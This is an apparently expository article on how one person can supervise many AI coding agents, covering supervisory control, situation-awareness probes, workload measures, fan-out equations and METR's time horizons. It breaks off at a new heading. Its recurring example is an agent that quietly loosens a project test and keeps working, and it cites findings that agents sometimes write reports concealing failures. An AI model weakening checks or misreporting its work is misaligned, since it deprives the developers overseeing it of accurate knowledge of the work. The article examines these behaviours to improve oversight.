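# Interfaces for one person supervising many AI agents: lessons from classrooms, air traffic control and multi-robot control

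## What it means to supervise many agents at once

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser, with little or no human input between steps. Since an agent can work unattended for minutes or hours, one person can run several at once. Programmers already do this routinely, and three sessions at once was the most common setup among the 14 developers whom Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed for *ParallelPilot* (2026). The person still has to set goals, watch progress, answer questions and judge results. Air traffic controllers, teachers whose classes work on computers, and operators of several robots do similar work, and much of the research on them predates AI agents.

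Suppose a developer has four coding agents running in four terminal windows. The first stopped twelve minutes ago to ask whether customer records without an email address should stay in the database. The second has finished fixing a page layout, but nobody has looked at the result. The third is working through a routine upgrade without trouble. The fourth is supposed to make a slow report load faster. It loosened one of the project's tests, which it judged too strict, and has kept building on that change. Its window looks like the third one's, with scrolling text and no errors.

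Agents commonly stall or drift from their instructions. The developers in Long and colleagues' interviews periodically discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer to a question, and the signals they missed most consistently were requests for clarification and errors, which needed immediate attention. Drift appears in the Reddit discussions collected in *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), where one developer wanted to be sure that the agent "doesn't make up criteria or change criteria as it goes". Asking an agent about its progress may not help, because *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents sometimes produce reports that conceal failures. A row of terminals doesn't help either. In *The Control Room for Agentic AI*, an article from the Swedish research institute RISE, Sverker Janson mentions having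 seven agent terminals open, and his colleague Laurynas Adomaitis says the terminal "visualizes nothing" as an interface.

### Supervisory control and its cycle

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment fit together, call this work supervisory control. A person sets goals, monitors and intervenes now and then, while automation does the moment-to-moment work. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compare it to managing staff, who turn a manager's general directions into detailed actions and summarize the results. Their stricter definition also requires the computer to close the control loop itself, sensing the effects of its actions and correcting them with only blanket authorization from the supervisor. A coding agent that runs a test, reads the failure and edits the code again meets that definition.

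Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the experience. The supervisor makes small adjustments constantly while monitoring. Less often, the supervisor returns to instructing after an intervention, and lessons feed back into planning only at long intervals. Sheridan's article *Automation* lists diagnosis as a separate step between monitoring and intervening.

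Park and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents and revised the supervision cycle to match what they saw. In their version, planning includes the first round of instructing, because an agent can act directly on a plan in ordinary language. They also separate reviewing finished work from monitoring, and add a waiting stage, in which the developer leaves an agent running and turns to something else.

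While waiting for one agent, a person can supervise a second and a third. The five-step cycle follows one task from beginning to end, but a person with four agents keeps switching between tasks at different stages. Each switch has its own short cycle: notice, choose, understand, decide, act, move on.

Noticing means registering that an agent's situation has changed. The developers in Long and colleagues' study reacted mainly to completions, requests for clarification, errors, and unexpected delays, such as a deployment that should take two or three minutes and is still running after ten. The agent that loosened the test produces none of these signals, so the developer will catch it only by checking unprompted. When more than one agent needs attention, the developer has to choose which to deal with first, which is usually called triage. In the example, the unanswered question is already holding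 up work, while the finished layout can wait unless another task depends on it.

Then the developer has to understand the agent's situation, which can be slow. One of Long and colleagues' interviewees "couldn't even remember what I had told Copilot", a coding assistant, in another session. Next, the developer decides whether to answer, redirect, stop, take over, or leave the agent alone. Acting on that decision may take a one-line reply or a correction by hand. The developers Park and colleagues studied made corrections themselves when these were simple or when they expected further prompting to be inefficient. To move on, the developer must leave the agent with enough to continue, remember what to check later, and pick up the details of a different task.

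Sheridan and Hennessy also described an ideal system for a supervisor who cannot follow everything. It would provide all the information a decision needs and no more, present it in the most understandable form, alert the supervisor to conditions that may need attention, and suggest possible actions. This is still a fair specification for an agent dashboard, though it leaves open which conditions deserve an alert and how far the suggestions should go.

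### Situation awareness

A supervisor's knowledge of what is going on is separate from how well the work turns out. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness, and most follow a definition that the engineer Mica Endsley published in 1995. It has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. A developer who sees that the first agent has stopped has reached the first level. At the second level, the developer knows that the agent stopped over a question about customer records and that another task depends on the answer. At the third, the developer expects that other task to fail in ten minutes if nobody replies. When an agent loosened a test, the developer may well have seen the edit without understanding what it meant.

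Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, reviewed 14 systematic reviews and report that situation awareness still lacks a universally accepted operational definition. One critic they quote calls it "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". Other researchers locate awareness in the whole system of people, tools and interfaces rather than in one person's head. The dispute is less of a problem for comparing dashboards, because an experimenter can ask a supervisor a factual question at a given moment and check the answer.

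Probe techniques test a person's awareness of a situation by asking questions during the task. In a freeze probe, such as the well-known Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter stops the task at an unpredictable moment, asks about the current situation, and compares the replies with those of experts who have full knowledge of it. In a real-time probe, the task continues while the experimenter asks one question at a time and records accuracy and response time. The usual version, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), also lets the person delay a question until a convenient moment. Writing good questions requires a detailed analysis of the job. *Situational Awareness Prediction for Remote Tower Controllers* (2025) broke the controllers' work into its component processes, marked each as sensing, understanding or predicting, and matched questions to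 them. A developer supervising agents might be asked "Which agents are waiting for you?", "Why did this test fail?" and "Which two agents are about to edit the same file?"

The evidence favours freeze probes. In a meta-analysis cited by Moens and colleagues, SAGAT detected a difference between study conditions, where theory predicted one, 85.5% of the time across 152 studies, and 94% of the time in the 64 studies that used it as intended. The figure for SPAM was 64%. SPAM scores also tend to vary with workload, perhaps because people can look up answers on the display or postpone questions until they are less busy. Freezing is awkward in live operations but should be less so with software agents, which an experimenter can often pause.

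Self-ratings are easier to collect than probe results, but they are much weaker evidence of awareness. Most studies in Moens and colleagues' review found no significant correlation between the most common self-rating scale and the probes, possibly because people rate their confidence and workload instead of their awareness. A developer's report of feeling better informed by a new dashboard is therefore only slight evidence that they are. Good results don't establish awareness either, because someone can approve a correct piece of code without reading it or knowing anything about it.

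### Mental workload

Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, define workload as the cost that a human operator incurs to achieve a particular level of performance. Workload in this sense depends on the task's requirements, the circumstances, and the operator's skills and perceptions, so two people supervising the same four agents can have quite different workloads. Workload differs from utilization, the share of working time that the supervisor spends on tasks, which an observer can measure with a clock.

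The standard measure of workload is the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s. Its six scales, usually running from 0 to 100, cover mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, performance, effort and frustration. *Bringing usability testing to the front lines*, an evaluation of infusion pumps with critical care nurses, phrases the temporal demand question in terms of how hurried or rushed the pace of the task was. The performance scale runs from good at 0 to poor at 100, so a high number is bad on every scale.

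NASA describes the overall score as a weighted average. To set the weights, the person looks at each of the 15 pairs of scales and picks the one that contributed more to the workload of the task. A scale's weight *w* is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5, and with ratings *r* the score is (*w*₁*r*₁ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15. The scales are weighted because people mean different things by workload, such as time pressure or effort. Many researchers now skip the weighting and use the ratings alone, a version known as the raw TLX.

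Hart and Staveland rely on operators' opinions of their workload because the experience is itself part of what matters, although the research on awareness warns against relying on opinion. Operators who consider their workload excessive may behave as though they are overloaded, shedding tasks or accepting a lower standard of performance, even when the objective demands are low. However, there is no true value to check a rating against. Hart and Staveland also warn that absolute comparisons across different types of task are generally not meaningful, so a designer can learn very little by comparing a controller's 60 with a developer's 60. It is safer to compare ratings of two dashboards used for the same task.

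Studies of dashboards need to measure both the supervisor's workload and their awareness of what the agents are doing, because an interface can reduce workload just by hiding information. A supervisor who sees less may feel relieved but lose track of the agents.

### Three older settings

A radar controller is responsible for a block of airspace. The display shows each aircraft as a symbol tagged with its identity, altitude and speed. The controller gives pilots headings, altitudes and speeds by radio, watches for aircraft on converging paths, and hands each flight to a colleague as it leaves the airspace. Much of the job is keeping aircraft far enough apart. FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation*, from the US aviation regulator's order for controllers, sets a minimum of 3 miles between aircraft less than 40 miles from a terminal radar antenna, and 5 miles farther out. The usual vertical standard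 is 1,000 feet, according to the magazine Flying. The controller directs pilots rather than computers, so this is not supervisory control in the strict sense. Pilots also notice when they are in trouble and call the controller, which an AI agent often fails to do.

A teacher with a live dashboard supervises perhaps 25 students working through exercises on laptops or tablets. The software records every answer, hint request and pause, and the dashboard shows who is progressing, who keeps making the same mistake and who has stopped. The teacher walks around the room, glances at the dashboard, chooses a student or group to help for a minute or two, and then moves on. Education researchers call this live management of many students or groups "orchestration". Part of the skill is holding back, because a struggling student may be learning, and helping too soon can spoil the exercise.

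Operating several robots is the job most similar to a developer's supervision of several agents. In a typical search task, the operator has a map of the robots' positions, a camera picture from each robot, and indicators for battery and faults. The robots drive or fly themselves between points the operator sets. The operator frees stuck robots, sends them to new places, and checks the camera pictures for the search target. While the operator attends to one robot, the others continue, stop, or wander.

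### How AI agents compare

The table compares the four kinds of work. Its entries describe typical cases, and the times in the last row are approximate.

| | Air traffic control | Classroom dashboard | Several robots | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the supervisor pause the work safely? | No. Aircraft can hold or slow down, but they keep flying and burning fuel | Yes, at the cost of lesson time | Ground robots usually; flying ones only while the battery or fuel lasts | Usually, except around actions that nobody can undo |
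| Is its state visible at a glance? | Yes: position, altitude and speed | Partly: answers and idle time, but not understanding | Mostly: position, battery, camera picture | Running, waiting or finished, yes; on track or not, no |
| Are the tasks alike? | Largely | Usually the same exercise | Often parts of one mission | Often not |
| Is there a clear standard of error? | Yes, a minimum distance | For exercises with one right answer | For collisions and stuck robots; less so for missed targets | For whatever the tests cover |
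| How long does a check take? | Seconds | Seconds on screen, a minute or more at the desk | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to hours |

The first row favours AI agents. An unanswered question delays a developer, while an unresolved conflict between two aircraft can kill people, so an agent dashboard can hold back some interruptions that a radar display could not. Logs and version control also let a developer review what an agent did and restart from an earlier point, though a second run may take a different course. However, Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, observes that ending an agent's run can discard context it has built up, and that agents may set off irreversible changes before any error becomes apparent. For example, an agent may have already sent an email or deleted files by the time somebody pauses it.

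Problems with agents are harder to show on a display than problems with flights. The designer of a radar display knows in advance which quantities matter, because they are the same for every flight. An agent decides what to do as it goes, based on its goal and what it finds, and Foster treats this as the main difference between agents and earlier automation. Nobody can therefore list beforehand all the variables that would show an agent going wrong. A dashboard can colour a window yellow when an agent stops to ask a question, but to flag the agent that loosened a test, it would need a way to judge whether the change was legitimate. Mitchell and colleagues note that open-ended output such as code often has no single correct answer to check against.

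Switching between tasks takes more effort when the tasks vary. An air traffic controller who turns from one aircraft to another applies the same rules to new numbers, while a developer who turns from a database question to a page layout has to recall a different goal, different files and different criteria for what counts as finished.

The older settings offer the least reassurance about checking. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. Three agents writing at once would then produce code 10 to 30 times as fast as one person could read it. The real gap is smaller because agents pause, but the fan-out, the number of agents one person can keep working effectively, depends heavily on how much of that output the person must read. How much people check also depends on trust. Sheridan and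 Hennessy argued that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems to them, regardless of how trustworthy it is. Operators who doubt a sound system spend much more time checking its low-level functions, and past some point they prefer to do the task themselves. A developer who trusts an unsound agent will get through the queue quickly and approve the loosened test.

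## Estimating how many agents one person can supervise

Since the early 2000s, robotics researchers have estimated fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once, with a short equation that compares how long a robot can work alone with how long the operator must spend on it. The equation is easy to apply to AI agents, but finding the right numbers for it is much harder, mainly because an agent can keep working after it has gone wrong.

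### The fan-out equation

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use a curve to show how a robot's effectiveness (its speed towards a goal, say) holds up for a while and then declines after the operator stops attending to it. Neglect time (NT) is the time until the curve drops below the minimum acceptable effectiveness, which the operator sets. It depends on the surroundings as well as the robot, since a robot on crowded ground gets stuck sooner. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to get the robot working acceptably again.

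Each robot therefore repeats a cycle of length NT + IT and needs the operator for IT of it. It takes up a share IT / (NT + IT) of the operator's time, which Olsen and Goodrich call robot attention demand. If all the robots are alike, the number that fills the operator's time completely is the inverse of that share:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a coding agent can work for 20 minutes before it needs 4 minutes of a developer's help. The agent takes up a sixth of the developer's time, so fan-out is 20/4 + 1 = 6. While the first agent works, the developer can spend 4 minutes on each of five others, then return to the first just as it needs help again.

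In 2004, Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, wrote the equation differently:

FO = AT / IT

Activity time, AT, is the average time a robot makes effective progress after an instruction. The two versions differ only in how they treat the time the operator spends interacting with the robot. If the robot is active for a fraction O of the interaction time, then AT = O × IT + NT. A car moves almost the whole time its driver is steering, so O is close to 1 and the two equations agree. A factory robot stands still while somebody sets it up, so O is 0 and the second equation gives a fan-out that is lower by one. Coding agents usually resemble the factory robot, because an agent that has asked a question does nothing until it gets an answer. The developer in the example has six agents in rotation, but on average only five are working.

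Both equations describe identical robots with independent tasks. Attention demand also works for a mix of different agents, because their shares of the developer's time can be added together. An agent that needs 10 minutes of help after every 10 minutes of work takes half of the developer's time, which leaves room for three agents that take a sixth each. These estimates are optimistic because the developer would have to work without a pause, which people can't do well for long, and reach every agent at exactly the right moment.

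A designer can raise fan-out by lengthening neglect time or shortening interaction time. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses neglect tolerance, a robot's capacity to keep performing without attention, to work out how autonomy and interface design together determine the operator's free time. Lengthening neglect time can also lengthen interaction time. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that accepts instructions in formal logic. It might run unattended for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so long that the robot needs more attention overall. A developer likewise loses time by spending an hour on a specification to avoid three short questions from an agent.

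Fan-out is also a poor measure of productivity. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Conversely, a faster AI model reduces neglect time. If the agents in the example worked twice as fast, each would need help after 10 minutes, and fan-out would drop from 6 to 3.5. The developer's output would not fall, because in both cases some agent completes a stretch of work every 4 minutes. Once a supervisor is fully occupied, the number of agents on the screen has little effect on output, which depends on how long each interaction takes and how much an agent gets done between interactions.

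### Experiments with simulated robots

Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: monitoring the robots and selecting one, recovering the context of its situation, working out what it should do, and giving the command. Monitoring takes longer as the number of robots grows, and recovering context takes longer as their situations become more varied. Interaction time therefore rises with fan-out, so doubling the neglect time will not quite double the number of robots one person can run. Olsen and Wood also found that giving the command took up a minor part of interaction time when people ran several robots, so a dashboard that only makes replying faster would leave most of that time unchanged.

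They tested the equation with simulated robots searching mazes for targets. The operator dragged a marker to show each robot where to go. Three kinds of robot shared the same controls. The "simple" robot drove straight at the marker and stopped at the first obstacle. The "bounce" robot slid around obstacles but got trapped in dead ends. The "plan" robot saw everything within a certain radius and computed a path through it.

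Olsen and Wood couldn't time interactions directly because most of an interaction happens in the operator's head. Instead, they divided measured activity time by measured fan-out and called the result interaction effort. If the equation is right, interaction effort should depend on the controls and stay the same for all three robots.

In the first sessions, some paid participants made little attempt to work quickly, and their fan-out was low even though videotapes showed they could have done better. Olsen and Wood then held races with cash prizes. Eight people at a time competed in eight races each, with 18 robots and 10 targets. The table gives the averages from two of these competitions, which differed only in obstacle density.

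| Robot | Obstacle density | Activity time | Fan-out | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35% | 4.36 | 1.46 | 3.06 |
| Bounce | 35% | 7.82 | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| Plan | 35% | 14.42 | 5.11 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 4.99 | 1.84 | 2.88 |
| Bounce | 22% | 11.36 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Plan | 22% | 24.18 | 9.09 | 2.69 |

The plan robots had more than three times the activity time and fan-out of the simple ones, and the bounce robots had about twice as much, while interaction effort barely changed. An analysis of variance showed no significant difference in effort between the robots in either competition. This is modest evidence that effort stayed the same, because each competition had only eight people and a study that small can easily miss a real difference.

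A third competition used a smaller display, so operators had to scroll around the maze. Interaction effort rose by 46% for the simple robots and by about 25% for the other two types. The measure therefore detected the worse interface, as a designer would want, but the uneven rise contradicts the equation. Olsen and Wood explain that fan-out for the simple robots had fallen to 1.12, so operators were doing a different kind of work, steering one robot almost continuously.

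Operators could supervise far fewer robots when the robots moved faster. Tripling the speed of the simple robots cut fan-out from 2.54 to 0.89, which means operators could not keep even one robot moving all the time. For the bounce robots, a fivefold increase in speed cut fan-out from 4.44 to 1.62. Interaction effort also fell, from 3.51 to 2.53, which Olsen and Wood attribute to operators having fewer robots to monitor and switch between.

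Results from other tasks can be much lower. For a simulated search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 2.30 with a robot that could plan and 1.66 with one that could not. Participants ran one robot at a time while solving puzzles on the side, and the study estimated fan-out from the share of time they spent on the robot.

### The plateau and task saturation

The most direct way to find fan-out is to add robots until the results stop improving. Total performance rises with each robot, levels off when the operator has no attention left, and may fall if the surplus robots are distracting. Olsen and Wood call the level stretch the fan-out plateau. If fan-out could be anywhere from 4 to 12 robots, an experimenter has to test each team size with many people, in tasks that may last from 20 minutes to several hours. To avoid so much testing, Olsen and Wood gave the operator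 far too many robots and counted how many were active on average.

The task can also cause a plateau. In Olsen and Wood's early tests, all the robots started in one corner, and the edge of the explored area was too short for many of them to work along it. Operators concentrated on the leading robots and neglected the ones behind. Fan-out also dropped near the end of each run, when few targets remained. Olsen and Wood use the term "task saturation" for cases like these, where the operator could handle more robots but adding them would not help with the task.

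Software projects saturate in both ways. A developer may have only three tasks that can proceed independently, or five agents may all need to edit the same few files. If a fifth agent adds nothing, the developer should find out which limit is responsible before blaming the dashboard, since a better interface will not create more independent tasks.

### Waiting for help

So far, each robot gets help as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped that condition. They studied drones and added wait time, WT, to the equation:

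FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Wait time is the time a drone queues while the operator is busy with another one, plus the time it waits because the operator has not noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell attribute the second delay to a loss of situation awareness. If each agent in the earlier example waits 4 minutes for help, fan-out falls from 6 to 20/(4 + 4) + 1 = 3.5.

To see how much waiting occurs, they had 12 people, nine of them with piloting experience, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. The drones flew preset routes, and the operator changed plans when threats or targets changed. Everyone completed two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that called for replanning and the other with 13. Three people used each of four displays:

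- a table of the schedule, in text
- the same schedule as a coloured timeline
- the timeline with busy periods highlighted and changes recommended
- the timeline with automation that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds, an arrangement known as management by exception

Delays averaged 35 seconds when drones queued for the operator's attention and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed a problem. Operators forgot to fire at a target, leaving the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a danger area without redirecting it. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of total waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. The total also includes the time drones waited while the operator worked on their problems.

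Cummings and Mitchell then calculated fan-out for the busier session with and without wait time. Including wait time lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The 36% fall was for management by exception, which should have removed most of the waiting. Operators using it still had to replan routes and check that each strike was appropriate, and they still overlooked drones that needed attention. The display with recommendations did badly in the busier session. Its users became fixated on improving the schedule, took longer to notice problems than the management-by-exception group, and let longer queues build up.

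The percentages are rough because they are based on three people per display. The wait times come from teams of four drones and would differ for smaller or larger teams. The most important finding for an agent dashboard is that operators lost far more time to problems they had not noticed than to queues. Handling each request faster would not have recovered the time lost to unnoticed problems.

Another difficulty is that the equation counts both delays in full as operator time. A queue takes none of the operator's time, because the operator is helping another drone. An unnoticed problem does waste the operator's time, because Cummings and Mitchell recorded one only when the operator was not doing any other task. In the earlier example, a developer who tolerates a 4-minute queue can keep seven agents in rotation, since each agent's cycle lasts 28 minutes and takes 4 minutes of the developer's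 time. The seventh agent adds no output, because six already kept the developer fully busy, but it does no harm.

Counting time in queues as lost capacity makes more sense for drones, which can be shot down or run out of fuel while they wait, than for software. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, summarizes a study by researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The study found that the company's agents spend more time waiting for human input than working. In the equation, that means IT + WT is larger than NT, so fan-out must be below 2. Yet some of the company's engineers have an agent that sorts requests from their other agents, which would be unnecessary with fewer than two. They evidently accept idle agents so that one is always ready for attention. The post adds that the study doesn't discuss whether it matters to the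 business that agents are busy.

Needless requests reduce fan-out too. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) argues that the usual equation describes ideal conditions, with no false alarms. If each agent in the example also made one needless request per cycle, and each request took 2 minutes to handle, interaction time would rise from 4 minutes to 6 and fan-out would fall from 6 to 4.3.

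### The supervisor's estimate

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without an operator. They put a robot at a random place in a maze, gave it a random goal, and timed it until it stopped making progress. These times were much longer than the periods people actually left robots alone. Operators intervened early when they foresaw dead ends, and they set nearby goals because they did not trust the robots to solve small problems. Activity time fitted the data better, but it depends on both what the robot can do and what the operator believes it can do.

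*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) replaces neglect time with two separate quantities, how long a robot can operate self-sufficiently and how long the person estimates it can. The robot's ability sets an upper bound, called the potential fan-out. The actual fan-out falls further below that bound as the gap between estimate and ability grows.

A developer who underestimates or overestimates how long agents can work alone will get less work from them. Suppose again that each agent can work for 20 minutes before needing 4 minutes of help. A developer who expects trouble after 10 minutes will return twice as often as necessary and can run only 3.5 agents. A developer who expects trouble after 30 minutes will leave each agent idle for 10 minutes of every 34. If that developer has six agents, an average of only 4.2 are working or getting help at any moment. The older equation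 would give a fan-out of 8.5 if it used the 30 minutes for which the developer leaves each agent alone.

*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes a computer game, based on an escape room, that the group built to compare fan-out models. The player directs a team of robots that fetch coloured keys and carry them to locks before time runs out. One robot alone is too slow to win. Whenever players deal with a robot, they estimate how long it will work independently. Afterwards they cannot watch it continuously, and see only its projected path and a countdown based on their estimate. The game records the number of active robots each second, which gives a measured fan-out to compare with the models' predictions. The first version of the game fixes each robot's speed and the duration of each task, so the experimenter also knows exactly how long the robot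 could have worked independently.

In *Fan-Out Revisited*, the new model predicted fan-out better than the two most common older models, both of which overestimated it. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) repeated the comparison in a new test environment with more uncertainty about the surroundings and the robots' behaviour. The new model was again more accurate, and it stayed bounded after a correction for measurement error, while the older models have no upper limit. In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, a dissertation covering three experiments, Perkins (2025) concludes that the match between a robot's capability and the person's attention, rather than autonomy alone, determines how far a team can grow. Perkins also extends the model to commands given to whole groups, an approach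 that makes it conceivable for one person to supervise 100 robots in a field exercise.

All three works come from the same group, and their robots are simpler than AI agents. Players could judge a robot's travel time from the length of its path, but developers have no comparable way to judge how long an agent will take to find a bug, so their estimates are probably worse. A dashboard could help by showing the developer's own guess next to how long similar tasks ran before they needed attention. This would address the gap that Perkins and colleagues identify, without requiring a better agent.

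### Neglect time for an AI agent

Researchers disagree about what neglect time means for robots. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (2020), a review, lists several interpretations, including the time until performance falls below expectation, the idle period, and the time a machine operates without user intervention. The first and last are nearly the same for a simple robot that stops at obstacles, but they can differ by hours for an AI agent.

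Of the four agents in the opening example, the one that stopped to ask about customer records reached the end of its neglect time when it asked. The one that finished the page layout reached it on completion, even though nothing had gone wrong. The agent doing the routine upgrade is still within its neglect time. The agent that loosened a test reached the end when it made that change, but it has kept running, so any count of active agents would include it. Olsen and Goodrich describe the same problem in their simple robot world, where a robot can close in on its target quickly while driving into a dead end that it will have to back out of.

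An AI agent therefore has two neglect times: the time until it stalls, which a computer can log, and the time until its work becomes unacceptable, which somebody has to judge, usually afterwards. A supervisor should leave the agent alone for no longer than the shorter of the two. That limit also depends on the task, since a loosened test may be harmless in a throwaway prototype but serious in a payment system.

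Drift also makes interaction time longer, because a drifting agent keeps adding work that somebody may have to undo. A stalled agent doesn't, so helping it takes about as long after an hour as after a minute, apart from the effort of remembering what it was doing. A developer might need 2 minutes to reverse the loosened test straight away, but 30 minutes once other changes depend on it. The fan-out equation treats interaction time as fixed, which is probably its most serious flaw when applied to drifting agents.

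Most published figures measure how far an agent gets before it stalls. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that its coding agent, Claude Code, was completing about 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months earlier. This measure is closer to activity time than to neglect time in the strict sense, because an agent can make a bad decision at the fifth action and carry on to the twentieth. Actions also vary in length, so the doubling does not mean a developer could leave the agent for twice as long.

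Checking agents' work also adds to interaction time. Surfing Complexity cites an estimate from the study of Anthropic's staff that an engineer or researcher would need 424 hours, at 250 words a minute, to read everything their agents write in a week. Nobody reads all of it, and much of it has no lasting interest. But a developer who tried would be more than nine working weeks behind after one week, and their fan-out would be below 1.

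### Why METR's time horizon is not a neglect time

The best-known figure for how long AI agents can work is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of public models in November 2026. A time horizon is not necessarily a suitable value for NT in the fan-out equation. If it were used that way, a model with a 27-hour time horizon at a 50% success rate and an hour of interaction would give an estimate of 28 agents per person.

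But the 27 hours are human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, while METR records how long they take. Agents attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the human completion time. The 50% horizon is the human completion time at which the agent's chance of success is 50%. It measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, and METR states that it is not how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At five times the human speed, an agent would finish a 27-hour task in under five and a half hours.

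The 50% success rate is a further problem, because neglect time ends when performance becomes unacceptable, and few supervisors would accept a result that fails half the time. The failures are also spread unevenly over the tasks. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A supervisor would therefore learn more from knowing what kind of task an agent has than from knowing how long it has been running.

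METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work because they are self-contained, come with precise instructions, and have results that a computer can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. The November update added more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. A supervisor who left an agent alone with such a task for hours would get little useful work from it, even if the model had a long time horizon on coding.

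Finally, the horizon does not include interaction time. Suppose an agent works for five hours on a 27-hour task, and a developer then needs two hours to check whether the result is sound. Fan-out is 5/2 + 1 = 3.5, an eighth of the earlier figure. About half of the checks will end in a rejection. A longer horizon lets a supervisor hand over larger tasks, but one person can run more agents only if checking time grows more slowly than the agent's working time.

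### Measuring fan-out from an agent dashboard

A dashboard can log most of the data for the equations by recording when a developer sends an instruction, when the agent stops, when the developer opens that agent's window, and when the developer replies. The time from instruction to stop is the activity time. The time from opening the window to replying is a rough interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell timed their operators in much the same way, using mouse clicks and time stamps. The time between the stop and the opening of the window is the wait. If the developer was busy with another agent during the wait, the stopped agent was probably in a queue; otherwise, the developer may not have noticed that it had stopped.

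These records can miss time a developer spends thinking about an agent while another window is open, or reading its changes in a separate program. Cummings and Mitchell could not tell how much of an interaction went to recovering context and how much to solving the problem. To measure drift, someone would have to review a sample of finished runs and mark where each first went wrong.

A developer can check the calculation by finding the number of agents at which output stops rising. They could work with two agents for several days, then three, then four, and record how much accepted work comes out per hour. Counting accepted work rather than running agents keeps the agent that loosened a test from inflating the result. Each trial has to last long enough for easy and difficult tasks to balance out, and it should include the time spent repairing mistakes that surface later. If the third agent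 raises output and the fourth does not, the developer can use the logs to find out whether the fourth spent its time in a queue, went unnoticed, or had nothing useful to do.

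## How busy a supervisor can be before performance falls

A supervisor who runs as many agents as the fan-out equation allows has no free time. People start to fall behind well before that point. Researchers usually describe how close a supervisor is to it by utilization, the share of time spent on tasks. This includes time spent noticing and thinking as well as acting, so a developer who spends 42 minutes of an hour answering agents and reading their work has a utilization of 70%. Cummings and Mitchell state that operators perform significantly worse above that level.

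### Where the 70% limit comes from

Cummings and Mitchell give three sources for the figure: a 1978 analysis of air traffic controllers' workload by Schmidt, a 1983 book by Rouse, and a 2007 experiment by Cummings and Guerlain. Lee, Kolling and Lewis describe two of them in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization*. Schmidt treated the controller as a server with a queue of tasks and found that the average delay increased rapidly as utilization rose from 65% to 75%. In Cummings and Guerlain's experiment, operators redirected cruise missiles, and their performance fell significantly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. A 2010 study by Cummings and other colleagues found the effect again in operators who controlled several drones with the help of planning software.

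Schmidt's result is about how long tasks wait, while the later two results are about how well people do them. A supervisor can be slow to reach an agent and still give it a good answer. The two experiments on performance share a lead researcher and a type of task.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues showed no sign of the threshold, though they call it robust. They had 28 students set the speeds of simulated aircraft to prevent collisions, working in stretches of one to four minutes with breaks of 8 to 30 seconds in between. Lee and colleagues counted utilization from the start of each break, so it began at a third or more and climbed to about 90% by the end of the stretch. The chance of an error rose in a straight line, from roughly 30% at 50% utilization to 33% at 70% and 36% at 90%. The experiment is an imperfect test of the threshold because new aircraft arrived at the same pace throughout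 each stretch, so utilization mostly reflected how long a student had worked since the last break.

Being busy also makes people slower to notice problems. In an experiment with 74 people, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010, *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*) found that vehicles waited longer for attention when the operator's utilization was high. A simulation that included this relationship matched the data better than one without it.

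The 70% limit is therefore a reasonable planning figure, but the experimental evidence for it is thin, and none of these studies involved AI agents. Utilization is also a coarse measure, as Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge, because it counts all kinds of interaction alike. A supervisor who spends 42 minutes of an hour writing one-line replies has the same 70% utilization as one who spends them tracing a subtle bug.

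### Why delays grow so steeply

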